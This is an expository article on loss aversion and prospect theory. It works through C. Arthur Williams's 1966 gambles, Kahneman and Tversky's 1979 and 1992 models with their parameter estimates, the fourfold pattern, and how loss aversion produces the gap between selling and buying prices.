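# Loss Aversion, Risk Seeking for Losses, and the Gap Between Selling and Buying Prices

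## The Williams gambles and the terms needed to read them

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Someone who turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 may be loss averse. Writers on decision making usually discuss it with two other findings. People who face a certain loss will often gamble to escape it, even on poor terms, and people tend to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave the best-known explanation in their 1979 paper *Prospect Theory*. Their central claim was that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, rather than by their total wealth afterward. Economists have disputed both the explanation and parts of the evidence.

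Some of the earliest evidence in that paper was published in 1966 by the insurance scholar C. Arthur Williams. His subjects considered a gamble with a 65% chance of winning 100 and a 35% chance of losing 100 exactly as good as not gambling. They also considered an 80% chance of losing 200 exactly as good as losing 100 for certain.

Kahneman and Tversky call such a gamble a prospect and write it as a list of outcomes, each followed by its probability. The prospect (x, p; y, q) pays x with probability p and y with probability q. They omit outcomes of zero. Williams's first gamble is (100, .65; −100, .35), and the second is (−200, .80), with an unwritten .20 chance of losing nothing.

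The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

- First gamble: .65 × 100 + .35 × (−100) = 65 − 35 = +30
- Second gamble: .80 × (−200) + .20 × 0 = −160

A person's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure amount he or she finds exactly as good. People are risk averse when their certainty equivalent is below the gamble's expected value and risk seeking when it is above. For the first gamble, the subjects' certainty equivalent was 0, which is 30 below the expected value, so they were risk averse. For the second, it was −100, which is 60 above the expected value, so the same subjects were risk seeking.

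The second choice looks odder when described as insurance. The sure loss of 100 is like a premium that removes an 80% chance of losing 200. An insurer would need to charge 160 to cover its expected claims, but Williams's subjects were barely willing to pay 100. They would presumably have refused to pay 110, even though the insurer would have lost an average of 50 per policy at that price.

### Subtracting 100 from everything

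Subtracting 100 from every amount in the first choice gives the amounts in the second. The win of 100 becomes 0, the loss of 100 becomes a loss of 200, and the sure 0 becomes a sure loss of 100. Adding or subtracting a constant in this way is called a translation.

| | First choice | First choice minus 100 | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better outcome | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Worse outcome | −100 | −200 | −200 |
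| Sure amount | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| Chance of the better outcome that makes the gamble as good as the sure amount | .65 | .65, if the subtraction has no effect on attitudes to risk | .20 |

In both choices the sure amount lies halfway between the two outcomes, so a person who went by expected value alone would ask for a .50 chance of the better outcome each time. Williams's subjects asked for .65 in the first choice and only .20 in the second.

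Payne, Laughhunn and Crum (1980), in *Translation of Gambles and Aspiration Level Effects in Risky Choice Behavior*, attribute to the decision theorist Johann Pfanzagl a "consistency principle" for translations: adding the same constant to every outcome of a gamble and to its certainty equivalent leaves the two equally good. Pfanzagl thought that many early treatments of expected utility had assumed this without saying so. The Williams figures violate the principle by a wide margin. This does not by itself violate expected utility theory, in which people weight the utility of each level of final wealth by its probability. For someone who thinks in terms of final wealth, the second choice is the same as the first but with 100 less in the bank, and a poorer person may have a different attitude to risk.

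A reference point could also explain these choices. If people measure outcomes from what they have now, the first gamble can bring either a gain or a loss, and its sure alternative leaves them where they are. In the second choice, the sure option is a loss, and only the gamble offers a chance of avoiding one. Payne and colleagues, who later ran their own translation experiments, also took Williams's data to suggest that shifting outcomes downwards makes people more risk seeking.

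A translation differs from a reflection, in which every gain becomes an equal loss. Kahneman and Tversky gave 95 people a choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain, about a month's income for a family at the time, and an 80% chance of 4,000. Only 20% took the gamble. When the same amounts were losses, 92% took it. This reversal is called the reflection effect. Williams's pair does not show it, though people sometimes cite the pair as if it did, because the mirror image of the first gamble would be (−100, .65; 100, .35), not the second gamble. The first gamble also isn't direct evidence of risk aversion among gains, since one of its two outcomes is a loss.

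### What Williams was asking

Williams's paper is titled *Attitudes toward Speculative Risks as an Indicator of Attitudes toward Pure Risks*. A speculative risk, such as a business venture or a bet, can end in gain or loss. A pure risk, such as fire or theft, can only end in loss or no change. The first gamble is speculative and the second is pure. Insurers cared whether one attitude indicated the other because it is easy to ask people about gambles, and the answers would be useful if they revealed how the same people felt about insurable risks.

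The accounts that made the experiment well known give few details. Kahneman and Tversky describe the two indifferences in two sentences, and Payne and colleagues mention only the direction of the result. Neither account includes the number of subjects, their occupations, whether any money was at stake, or whether .65 and .80 are averages, medians or something else. These omissions are reason enough to treat the figures as an illustration of a pattern and to rely on other data as evidence for it.

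How the subjects reached indifference is also missing. Experimenters commonly find this point in one of two ways. They can fix the gamble and ask what sure amount would be as good, which gives a certainty equivalent directly, or they can fix all the amounts, including the sure one, and ask what probability would make the gamble just acceptable. In Williams's pair, the amounts are round and evenly spaced, with the sure amount at the midpoint both times, while the probabilities are uneven. These numbers suggest that Williams fixed the amounts and asked for the probability, though this is an inference. Insurance research of the period did use questions of this type. Slovic, Weinstein and Lichtenstein (1967), in *Sex Differences in the Risks a Person Selects for Himself*, describe a 1964 questionnaire by M. R. Greene that asked 56 teachers about hypothetical gambles and about the odds of success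 they would require in risky business situations.

The two methods should agree for a person with settled preferences, but experiments give reason to doubt that they do. In *Choice Under Uncertainty*, Machina (1990) reviews a 1971 study in which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets. One bet in each pair had the better chance of winning and the other had the larger prize. People often chose the safer bet and then put a higher price on the one with the larger prize. In one experiment, 127 of 173 subjects did so in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that choices depend more on the probabilities and prices depend more on the amounts. If so, asking for a probability and asking for an amount could give different results for the same person, and the exact size of the gaps in Williams's data is less reliable than their direction.

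Later work has mostly not supported the idea that attitudes to gambles would reveal attitudes to insurable risks. In an experiment with two-outcome gambles, *Are Risk-Attitudes Related Across Domains and Response Modes?* found only weak associations between the same person's risk preferences for gains, for losses and for mixtures of the two. Williams returned to the subject with the statistician John Neter in *Performance of the Expected Utility Method and Two Other Normative Methods* (1973), in which thirty-six insurance professionals applied three decision methods to two insurance problems. The expected utility method almost always recommended buying no insurance, and its advice rarely matched the professionals' preferences. The method would give the same advice to anyone whose utility curve came from answers like those of 1966.

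*Risk Taking and Problem Context in the Domain of Losses* (1980) reports that people were more risk averse when a choice between losses was worded as an insurance problem than when the identical choice was worded as a gamble. A much larger experiment, *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, measured the risk attitudes of 1,730 people in several ways and used the results in seventeen models of choice. The measures correlated somewhat with the insurance people chose, but every model predicted those choices poorly, often less accurately than random guessing.

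People tend to seek risk when a loss is moderately or very likely and to avoid it when the loss is unlikely (Wakker, 2025, *The History of Prospect Theory for Risk and Its Future for Ambiguity*). The loss of 200 in Williams's second gamble had a probability of .80, so it is a poor model of the unlikely losses that most insurance policies cover, such as house fires.

### Before 1979

Seventeenth-century mathematicians such as Pascal and Fermat took the expected value of a gamble to be its worth. Nicholas Bernoulli gave a counterexample in 1728. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives $1 if that happens on the first toss, with the prize doubling for each further toss needed. The expected value is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay more than a moderate sum to play. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer answered that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before.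 Machina calculates that the gamble's certainty equivalent is about $9 for a person with $50,000 whose utility is the logarithm of wealth.

A person whose utility curve flattens in this way is risk averse in every choice, and economists long considered this normal. According to Wakker, they knew of exceptions, especially gambling, but treated them as noise. In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage tried to explain why people both gamble and buy insurance by adding an upward bend to the utility curve at higher levels of wealth. The same year, in what Wakker calls the first experiment on risky choice, the psychologists Malcolm Preston and Philip Baratta attributed their results to probability weighting. This means that people weight each outcome by a decision weight that differs from its stated probability, so an 80% chance may count for less than .80 and a 1% chance for more than .01. Economists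 at the time commonly dismissed this analysis as a misunderstanding.

Harry Markowitz came closest to the later theory. In 1952 he proposed measuring utility from current wealth, with one curve shape for gains and another for losses, and allowed that the reference point might sometimes move away from current wealth. Scholten and Read summarise his evidence, an informal survey, in *Anomalies to Markowitz's Hypothesis and a Prospect-Theoretical Interpretation*. Respondents would rather take a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million than lose $1 million for certain, but would rather lose 10 cents for certain than take a one-in-ten chance of losing $1. Markowitz had therefore noted risk seeking for losses fourteen years before Williams, but only for large losses. Later tests of this pattern have given mixed results.

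Williams's paper was one of several in the following decades to find that people were cautious in one range of outcomes and took risks in another. *A Prescriptive Model of Averse-Prone Risk Attitudes* lists it with work by Grayson (1960), Green (1963), Swalm (1966) and Halter and Dean (1971). Peter Fishburn and Gary Kochenberger re-examined those four studies and a fifth in a 1979 review, which Kahneman and Tversky cite as evidence that risk seeking is common when people choose between losses.

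### Three separate claims

People often run together three claims that need different evidence.

**Losses outweigh equal gains.** This is loss aversion in the strict sense, and λ is the ratio of the weight of a loss to the weight of an equal gain. If λ = 2, losing 100 counts twice as much as winning 100. With linear utility and undistorted probabilities, an even chance of winning or losing 100 is then worth .50 × 100 − .50 × 2 × 100 = −50, and the person refuses it. Testing for loss aversion requires a gamble with both a possible gain and a possible loss, because the two have to be weighed against each other. Williams's first gamble has both. Loss aversion could explain the demand for a 65% chance of winning, but so could a flattening utility curve or a distorted sense of probability.

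**People seek risk among losses.** Loss aversion does not imply this. In Williams's second choice, λ = 2 doubles both sides, turning the sure loss into −200 and the expected loss from the gamble into −320, so the sure loss is still the better option. Diminishing sensitivity could explain a preference for the gamble. It means that each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. If the second 100 of a loss hurts much less than the first, losing 200 is not twice as bad as losing 100. Probability weighting could also explain the preference, if a chance of .80 counts for less than .80. Someone with either trait could weigh gains and losses equally, and would then gamble to escape a sure loss while being indifferent to an even bet of 100 against 100.

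**Owners ask more than buyers offer.** Willingness to accept (WTA) is the lowest price at which an owner would sell, and willingness to pay (WTP) is the highest price a non-owner would pay. The endowment effect is the finding that owners of a good value it more than otherwise similar non-owners do. It appears as WTA above WTP, or as reluctance to trade one good for another. The good can be a riskless object such as a mug or a pen, but experimenters can also ask for buying and selling prices for a gamble, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did. Loss aversion would produce a gap if the seller felt the sale as a loss and the buyer felt the purchase as a gain. A seller's habit of opening with a high price would also produce one. Williams's subjects compared gambles with sure amounts and traded nothing, so their answers are not direct evidence for or against the endowment effect.

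## The prospect theory account of the gambles

Kahneman and Tversky cited Williams's gambles only as an example. Their own evidence came from questionnaires, including four choices that they presented once with gains and once with equal losses.

| Choice | When the amounts were gains | When the amounts were losses |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of 4,000 | 80% took the sure 3,000 | 92% took the chance of 4,000 |
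| A 25% chance of 3,000, or a 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% took the chance of 4,000 | 58% took the chance of 3,000 |
| A 90% chance of 3,000, or a 45% chance of 6,000 | 86% took the chance of 3,000 | 92% took the chance of 6,000 |
| A 0.2% chance of 3,000, or a 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 73% took the chance of 6,000 | 70% took the chance of 3,000 |

Ninety-five people answered each problem in the first two rows, and 66 answered each problem in the last two. The majority preference reversed in every row, although the 58% majority was not statistically significant.

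The first two rows also conflict with expected utility theory. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four. Under that theory, someone who prefers a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000 must value 3,000 at more than 80% of the value of 4,000, and dividing both probabilities by four should not change their preference. Most people reversed their choice, which Kahneman and Tversky called the certainty effect. Certainty seems to make gains more attractive and losses more unpleasant. A general liking for certainty would not explain the results, because only 8% took the sure loss of 3,000, even though it had a better expected value than the gamble (−3,000 against −3,200) and no variance.

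The respondents were students and university faculty, mainly in Israel, who made hypothetical choices anonymously in booklets of up to a dozen problems. They were told that there was no correct answer. Groups in Stockholm and Michigan answered some of the problems in essentially the same way. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged the doubts about hypothetical choices but thought the other methods had serious drawbacks too. Field data allow only crude tests, since researchers cannot measure people's probabilities and utilities well outside the laboratory. Experiments with real payments usually involve small stakes and many repetitions of similar gambles, so it is hard to generalise from them. Asking people what they would do is simpler, and it works if they know how they would choose and have no reason to hide it. The respondents seem to have had no reason to hide their choices. It is less safe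 to assume that they knew how they would choose between losses, since few students can have faced a choice between losing a month's family income and risking a larger loss. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, a study of 4,098 people in 19 countries, found most of the 1979 effects again, with the reflection effect the least consistent of them.

### Final wealth or changes in wealth

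Williams's figures don't show whether people gambled in the second choice because that choice would leave them poorer. Two other problems in the 1979 paper address this by keeping final wealth the same in both.

Kahneman and Tversky asked 70 people to imagine that they had just received 1,000 and could now have either another 500 for certain or an even chance of another 1,000. Of these, 84% took the sure 500. They asked a different group of 68 to imagine that they had received 2,000 and had to choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. This time 69% gambled. Both groups were choosing between being 1,500 richer for certain and an even chance of being 1,000 or 2,000 richer. The second problem is a translation of the first, like Williams's pair, except that a larger bonus makes up for the amount subtracted. Anyone who thought in terms of final wealth would have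 answered both problems the same way.

The respondents apparently ignored the bonus, which was common to both options, and looked only at what they could win or lose after receiving it. Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory on this result.

### How people value a gamble in the theory

Kahneman and Tversky divided a choice into two stages. People first edit the options into a simpler form. They code outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, combine chances of the same outcome, and cancel whatever the options share. They also separate out any amount that is certain, so a 40% chance of losing 400 with a 60% chance of losing 100 becomes a sure loss of 100 plus a 40% chance of losing 300 more. They then evaluate what remains. For a prospect such as Williams's first gamble, the value is

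V(x, p; y, q) = π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y).

Here v is the value of a gain or loss, with v(0) = 0, and π is the decision weight a person gives a stated probability. Expected utility theory has the same form but uses probabilities instead of π and final wealth instead of gains and losses.

The value function v has a reference point for the same reason that lukewarm water can feel hot or cold, depending on what the hand is used to. It also shows diminishing sensitivity to gains and losses, although Kahneman and Tversky allowed for exceptions, such as a loss large enough to force someone to sell a house.

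To test for diminishing sensitivity separately from decision weights, Kahneman and Tversky offered a choice between a 25% chance of 6,000 and a gamble with a 25% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 2,000. Every nonzero outcome has the same probability, so π(.25) cancels and the choice depends on whether v(6,000) is larger than v(4,000) + v(2,000). With gains, 82% chose the second gamble, while 70% chose the single chance of losing 6,000 when the amounts were losses. Both majorities fit diminishing sensitivity. Fishburn and Kochenberger's review of utility curves for 30 business decision makers gave some further support, since only three of them were risk averse for both gains and losses.

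Third, v is steeper for losses than for gains. The 1979 paper has little data on this. Its numbered problems contain only gains or only losses, so none of them can show loss aversion, and Williams's first gamble is the only mixed gamble in the paper with a recorded response. Kahneman and Tversky relied mostly on the observation that people dislike even bets to win or lose the same amount, and dislike them more as the stakes rise. They also noted that all but one of the curves in Fishburn and Kochenberger's review were considerably steeper for losses. In *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), they called this property "loss aversion" and added that most of a sample of undergraduates would not stake $10 on a coin toss if they stood to win less than $30.

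### The 1992 version

The 1979 formula can rate a worse gamble above a better one. Wakker says a student, Chew Soo Hong, first pointed out this flaw to Kahneman. A 10% chance of winning 100 is better than a 5% chance of 100 plus a 5% chance of 99. But people seem to give small probabilities more weight than they deserve. If a 5% chance has a weight of .13 and a 10% chance a weight of .19, the worse gamble gets a total weight of about .26, and the formula rates it higher. Kahneman and Tversky had to assume that people notice and reject such options while editing.

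John Quiggin found a better solution. He applied the weighting function to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, instead of to each outcome's own probability. The weight of the 99 is then the weight of a 10% chance minus the weight of a 5% chance, or about .06, and the better gamble gets the higher value. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) applies this method separately to gains, counting from the best outcome, and to losses, counting from the worst. Williams's gambles have at most one gain and one loss each, so each outcome gets the weight of its own probability.

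They also gave the functions a definite form:

- Gains: v(x) = x^α
- Losses: v(x) = −λ(−x)^β
- Weight of a probability of gain: w⁺(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)
- Weight of a probability of loss: w⁻(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ)

If all five parameters equal 1, the formulas give expected value. Values of α and β below 1 produce diminishing sensitivity, and a λ above 1 produces loss aversion. Values of γ and δ moderately below 1 raise the weight of small probabilities and lower the weight of medium and large ones.

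To estimate the parameters, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford who had no special training in decision theory. Each attended three one-hour sessions. A computer displayed a gamble, its expected value and seven sure amounts spread between the gamble's best and worst outcomes, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. The computer then showed seven more closely spaced amounts around the point where the student had switched. Instead of asking students to name a price, Tversky and Kahneman calculated the certainty equivalent as the midpoint between the lowest amount the student accepted and the highest amount the student rejected in the second list. The students completed this procedure for 28 gambles with only gains and 28 with only losses, and answered eight further problems that mostly involved mixed gambles.

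The median estimates were:

| Parameter | What it governs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| α | Curvature for gains | .88 |
| β | Curvature for losses | .88 |
| λ | Loss aversion | 2.25 |
| γ | Probability weighting for gains | .61 |
| δ | Probability weighting for losses | .69 |

An exponent of .88 curves the value function only mildly, so a gain of 200 is worth 1.84 times a gain of 100. The probability weighting is stronger, with a 50% chance given a weight of .42 for gains and .45 for losses.

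The students received $25 for taking part, whatever they chose. Tversky and Kahneman defended this by saying they and others had found little difference between paid and unpaid choices of this kind. They also cited an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in Beijing, where students in the high-payoff condition earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Those students still priced a 5% chance of winning at an average of three times its expected value. But they couldn't lose money on the bets, so the experiment doesn't show whether people seek risk when they could really lose that much.

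The evidence for loss aversion came from the further problems. In four of them, the students said how large a gain they would need to accept a gamble with equal chances of that gain and a given loss. The median answers were about twice the loss, at $61 for a loss of $25, $101 for $50, $202 for $100 and $280 for $150.

Another comparison is closer to Williams's pair because it uses a translation. One gamble gave an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. A second had a possible loss of $50, and the students had to say what prize would make it just as good as the first. The median answer was $112, so they wanted $62 more in winnings to make up for $30 more in losses. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to every fixed amount, which turned the losses into gains. The students now wanted only $29 more at the top to make up for $30 less at the bottom. In a second problem, the ratio of the increase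 at the top to the decrease at the bottom was 2.01 before the translation and 1.35 after it. The ratio should fall in this way if zero is the reference point, because the translated gambles have no losses. If the students had simply cared more about the worse outcome of any gamble, it should have stayed near 2.

However, these answers do not match the published λ very closely. With the other median estimates, a λ of 2.25 means that a person would need a prize of about $274 to risk losing $100 on a coin toss, but the median answer was $202. The four coin-toss answers imply a λ between about 1.6 and 2.0.

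### The fourfold pattern

The 1992 experiment found risk seeking for both gains and losses, depending on the probability. The table compares the students' median certainty equivalents with those calculated from the median parameters.

| Gamble | Expected value | Median certainty equivalent | From the formula | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | 5 | 14 | 10 | Risk seeking |
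| 95% chance of winning $100 | 95 | 78 | 77 | Risk averse |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −5 | −8 | −8 | Risk averse |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −95 | −84 | −83 | Risk seeking |

Tversky and Kahneman called this the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students showed all four parts of it. Choices were risk seeking 87% of the time when the chance of losing was at least 50%, and risk averse 80% of the time when it was 10% or less. Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund, in *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, also found the pattern with real payoffs when people priced gambles.

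The pattern follows from the formulas in a few steps. Take a gamble that loses x with probability p and otherwise loses nothing, and let c be the sure loss that is exactly as bad. Then

−λc^β = −λw⁻(p)x^β.

Both sides contain λ, so it cancels, leaving

c = x · w⁻(p)^(1/β).

The same happens with any number of losses, because every term in the value of every option is multiplied by λ. Loss aversion therefore has no effect on choices between losses. It matters only when the choice includes both gains and losses, whether in the same option or in different ones.

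The person is risk seeking if c is smaller than the expected loss, px. This is the case when w⁻(p) is less than p^β. For gains the person is risk seeking when w⁺(p) is greater than p^α. With the median estimates, the numbers are:

| Probability | p^.88 | w⁺(p) | w⁻(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | .07 | .13 | .11 |
| .95 | .96 | .79 | .85 |

At a probability of .05, both weights are above the threshold, so people seek risk with gains and avoid it with losses. At .95 both weights are below it, and these attitudes reverse. Diminishing sensitivity alone would make people avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses at every probability. Overweighting small probabilities reverses this for long shots. The switch comes at a probability of about one in four, which is consistent with the students' answers. Their median certainty equivalent was exactly $25 for a 25% chance of winning $100, and −$23.50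 for a 25% chance of losing $100.

The 1979 paper had already reported risk seeking for unlikely gains and risk aversion for unlikely losses. In one problem, roughly equivalent to buying a lottery ticket, 72% of respondents preferred a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 to a sure gain of 5. In another, roughly equivalent to buying insurance, 83% preferred a sure loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000.

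The median parameters do less well with some of the other 1979 problems. They predict the majority choice in six of the eight problems in the first table. They fail on both versions of the third row, where they give a slightly higher value to the 45% chance of winning 6,000 and the 90% chance of losing 3,000, while 86% and 92% of people chose the other option. They also fail on the problem that divided 6,000 into 4,000 and 2,000, where most people chose the divided gamble. The 4,000 and the 2,000 each have a 25% chance, but the 1992 rule gives them weights of .29 and .13, so the single prize of 6,000 has the higher value. The 1992 estimates are a good summary of 25 students' answers to one set of gambles, but it would be a mistake to treat them as constants.

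### Fitting the theory to Williams's answers

Kahneman and Tversky proved that prospect theory implies a shift towards risk seeking when subtracting the same amount from every outcome turns an acceptable mixed gamble into a choice between losses. Their proof covers subtractions smaller than the possible win, but it also works for Williams's pair, where the subtraction equals the win. Suppose someone finds the first gamble just acceptable. Subtracting 100 from each of its outcomes gives a 35% chance of losing 200.

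1. Because of diminishing sensitivity, losing 200 is less than twice as bad as losing 100. So π(.35)v(−200) is better than π(.35)v(−100) counted twice.
2. The first gamble is worth zero, so one of those two terms, π(.35)v(−100), equals −π(.65)v(100). Because of loss aversion, this is better than π(.65)v(−100).
3. The gamble is therefore better than [π(.35) + π(.65)]v(−100). The two weights add up to less than 1, so it is also better than v(−100), the sure loss.

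Under Pfanzagl's consistency principle, the person would have been indifferent between the 35% chance and the sure loss. The proof gets the direction right, but its prediction is modest, because a 35% chance of losing 200 has an expected value of −70 and many cautious people would prefer it to losing 100. Williams's subjects were indifferent between losing 100 for sure and an 80% chance of losing 200. Explaining their indifference requires numerical values for v and π.

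The simplest assumption is that people use the stated probabilities. If losing 200 has a value of −100 on an arbitrary scale, the second gamble gives v(−100) = .80 × −100 = −80. The first gamble gives .65 × v(100) = .35 × 80 = 28, so v(100) is about 43. Going up from −200 to −100 is therefore worth 20, from −100 to 0 is worth 80, and from 0 to +100 is worth about 43. The ratio of 80 to 43 is λ, which equals .65/.35, or about 1.86.

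These steps show why reference points are attractive here. If utility flattened as wealth rose, each step would be smaller than the one before, but the step from −100 to 0 is four times the one below it. Someone could still draw the curve over final wealth, but its steepest part would have to lie just below each person's current wealth.

The step of 20 looks too small, though, since it means the second 100 of a loss hurts only a quarter as much as the first. Probability weighting makes the curve more believable, because the reduced weight of an 80% chance then explains some of the second gamble's appeal. The next table repeats the calculation with Tversky and Kahneman's weights.

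| | Stated probabilities | 1992 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a 65% chance of winning | .65 | .503 |
| Weight of a 35% chance of losing | .35 | .360 |
| Weight of an 80% chance of losing | .80 | .669 |
| λ, from a gain and a loss of 100 | 1.86 | 1.40 |
| Badness of losing 200 relative to losing 100 | 1.25 | 1.49 |
| Loss exponent, β | .32 | .58 |

With these weights, λ falls to .503/.360, or about 1.40. Someone who underweights a 65% chance of winning will demand good odds even without much loss aversion. The exponent β must satisfy 2^β = 1/.669, which gives .58. The value function is still far more curved than the 1992 median of .88 implies.

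Two indifferences determine two unknowns, so nearly any pair of answers would have produced some λ and some β, and the fit therefore does not test the theory. A stricter approach takes all the 1992 medians as given and works out what they imply for Williams's gambles. The first gamble would have a certainty equivalent of about −10, and a person would need a 79% chance of winning to accept it, compared with the 65% that Williams reported. The second would have a certainty equivalent of about −127, compared with −100. Diminishing sensitivity alone would move it from the expected value of −160 to −155, and probability weighting alone would move it to −134, so most of the predicted risk seeking comes from the weights. By these estimates a person would accept at most a 64% chance of losing 200 to avoid a sure loss of 100, whereas Williams's subjects accepted 80%. In both choices his subjects were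 more willing to take risks than the 1992 medians imply, and it is hard to say why without knowing who they were or how Williams questioned them.

The λ estimated from such data also depends on the unit of money if the exponents for gains and losses differ. The 1.40 compares a loss of 100 with a gain of 100. If β is .58 and α is .88, that ratio changes with the size of the stakes, and λ would be about 5.6 with amounts in dollars and 22 with amounts in cents. Equal exponents avoid the problem. In *A note on the utility function under prospect theory*, al-Nowaihi, Bradley and Dhami (2008) proved that equal exponents are required if people are loss averse and if multiplying all the stakes in a gamble by some number always multiplies its certainty equivalent by the same number. The same conditions require identical weighting functions for gains and losses, which the 1992 medians of .61 and .69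 only approximate. In *An Index of Loss Aversion*, Köbberling and Wakker (2005) proposed a measure that does not depend on the unit of payment and that separates loss aversion from the curvature of utility and from probability weighting.

The reference point is a larger source of uncertainty. The calculations above assume that Williams's subjects counted the sure loss of 100 as a loss. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that someone who expects to buy insurance, perhaps because friends have it, may already treat the premium as spent. For that person, paying the 100 is neutral, and going without insurance offers a 20% chance of being 100 better off and an 80% chance of being 100 worse off. λ no longer cancels in this mixed gamble, which is very unattractive with the 1992 medians, so the person would pay the premium. That would fit the finding that people take fewer risks with losses when the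 wording mentions insurance, but it also means that the theory can accommodate either answer to Williams's second question. A researcher has to know people's reference point beforehand to predict which answer they will give, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that they had no formal theory of how people frame a choice.

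## The endowment effect as a result of loss aversion

We can usually tell what someone owns, but it's hard to tell whether they already treat an insurance premium as spent. In 1980, the economist Richard Thaler extended prospect theory from gambles to ordinary goods, using ownership as the reference point. Selling a mug then counts as a loss and buying one as a gain, so loss aversion would lead owners to ask more than buyers offer, a pattern Thaler named the endowment effect.

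*Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect* (Franciosi, Kujal and colleagues, 1994) explains part of Thaler's argument, that people give more weight to money they pay out than to money they pass up, because the first is a loss and the second only a forgone gain. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, describe a wine-loving economist who had bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle and could now sell it at auction for $200. The economist occasionally drank a bottle, but would neither sell one at $200 nor buy another at that price. Drinking a bottle already owned means giving up $200, which ought to hurt as much as paying $200 for one.

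In Thaler's survey, people wanted roughly ten to a hundred times as much money to accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of sudden death as they would pay to remove an identical risk they already faced. Economists had expected only a negligible gap between selling and buying prices unless the good was valuable enough to change how rich the person felt.

Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, turned the idea into a general theory of consumer choice. Economists draw a person's tastes as indifference curves, each of which joins combinations of goods that they find equally good. In the standard theory, these curves don't depend on what the person owns. In Tversky and Kahneman's theory, the curves bend at the reference point, and a change of reference point can reverse a preference.

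Four people deciding between a mug and $5 show how loss aversion produces the endowment effect. One has neither and may take either. Another has both and must give one up. A third has the mug and can sell it for $5, and a fourth has $5 and can buy the mug. Each will end up with the mug or the $5, but the person with both and the seller see going without the mug as a loss, while the other two see having it as a gain. Loss aversion therefore makes the mug more important to the person with both and to the seller than to the other two.

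### Deriving the two prices

Suppose that someone with neither the mug nor the money finds the mug exactly as good as an amount of cash g. For an owner, losing the mug is λ times as bad as gaining it would be good. Money received for it is a gain, so the owner will sell only for

WTA = λg.

The buyer's price depends on whether the buyer sees the payment as a forgone gain or as a loss. If it is a forgone gain, the buyer will pay up to the full value of the mug, so WTP = g. If it is a loss, each dollar counts λ times as much, so the buyer will pay only up to the point where λ × WTP = g, which gives WTP = g/λ. *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) uses this second version in its account of the standard theory. The table applies both versions to a mug worth $4 as a gain, with the λ of 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from gambles.

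| | Money spent is a forgone gain | Money spent is a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's highest price (WTP) | $4.00 | $1.78 |
| Owner's lowest price (WTA) | $9.00 | $9.00 |
| WTA divided by WTP | λ = 2.25 | λ² = 5.06 |

The second column assumes that people are equally averse to losing money and losing mugs, which need not be true. If each has its own λ, the ratio of the selling price to the buying price is the λ for the mug multiplied by the λ for money. The first column is the special case in which the λ for money is 1.

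The calculation also assumes that the value of money is linear. If value is instead proportional to the amount raised to the power .88, as Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the ratios become about 2.5 and 6.3.

### Whether buyers feel a payment as a loss

Inferring loss aversion from prices requires choosing between the two versions. If sellers ask five times what buyers offer, λ is 5 under the first version and about 2.2 under the second, and only 2.2 is close to the estimates from gambles.

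The versions also differ on whether buyers feel everyday payments as losses. In their 1991 article, Kahneman, Thaler and the economist Jack Knetsch wrote that buyers do not treat money spent on normal purchases as a loss unless the price seems unusually high. If buyers felt every payment as a loss, those with a λ of 2.25 would buy a $40 shirt only if it was worth at least $90 to them. Kahneman and colleagues added that a shopkeeper suffers no loss when selling stock, and that loss aversion should mainly affect people who bought a good to use it.

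Nathan Novemsky and Kahneman later proposed a more general rule in *The Boundaries of Loss Aversion* (2005), that people show no loss aversion for things they give up "as intended". For example, shoppers intend to spend their money, and shopkeepers intend to sell their stock. They described their experimental support as preliminary. A published reply, *When Do Losses Loom Larger Than Gains?*, urged caution in applying their results to ordinary commerce and suggested that emotional attachment affects how much giving up an item feels like a loss. The rule is plausible, but it needs an independent measure of what people intend. Otherwise, a researcher could explain any absence of a gap between selling and buying prices by saying that the owner must have meant to sell.

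Kahneman also tested the question with people who disagreed with him. *Testing competing models of loss aversion* (Bateman, Kahneman and colleagues, 2005) describes an adversarial collaboration in which the two sides designed an experiment to find out whether people giving up money for goods see the payment as a loss or as a forgone gain. According to *Is there loss aversion in buying*, an account of the same project, the dispute began when each side ran an experiment that rejected standard consumer theory but supported a slightly different alternative. The joint results were not decisive, but Bateman and colleagues concluded that they were broadly consistent with people seeing payments as losses, which counts against the position Kahneman had taken in 1991.

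Both findings could be correct, because a student who is unexpectedly asked to buy a mug in class has set no money aside for it, unlike a shopper who went out to buy one. If both are correct, laboratory experiments may produce a larger gap than the same people would show in a shop.

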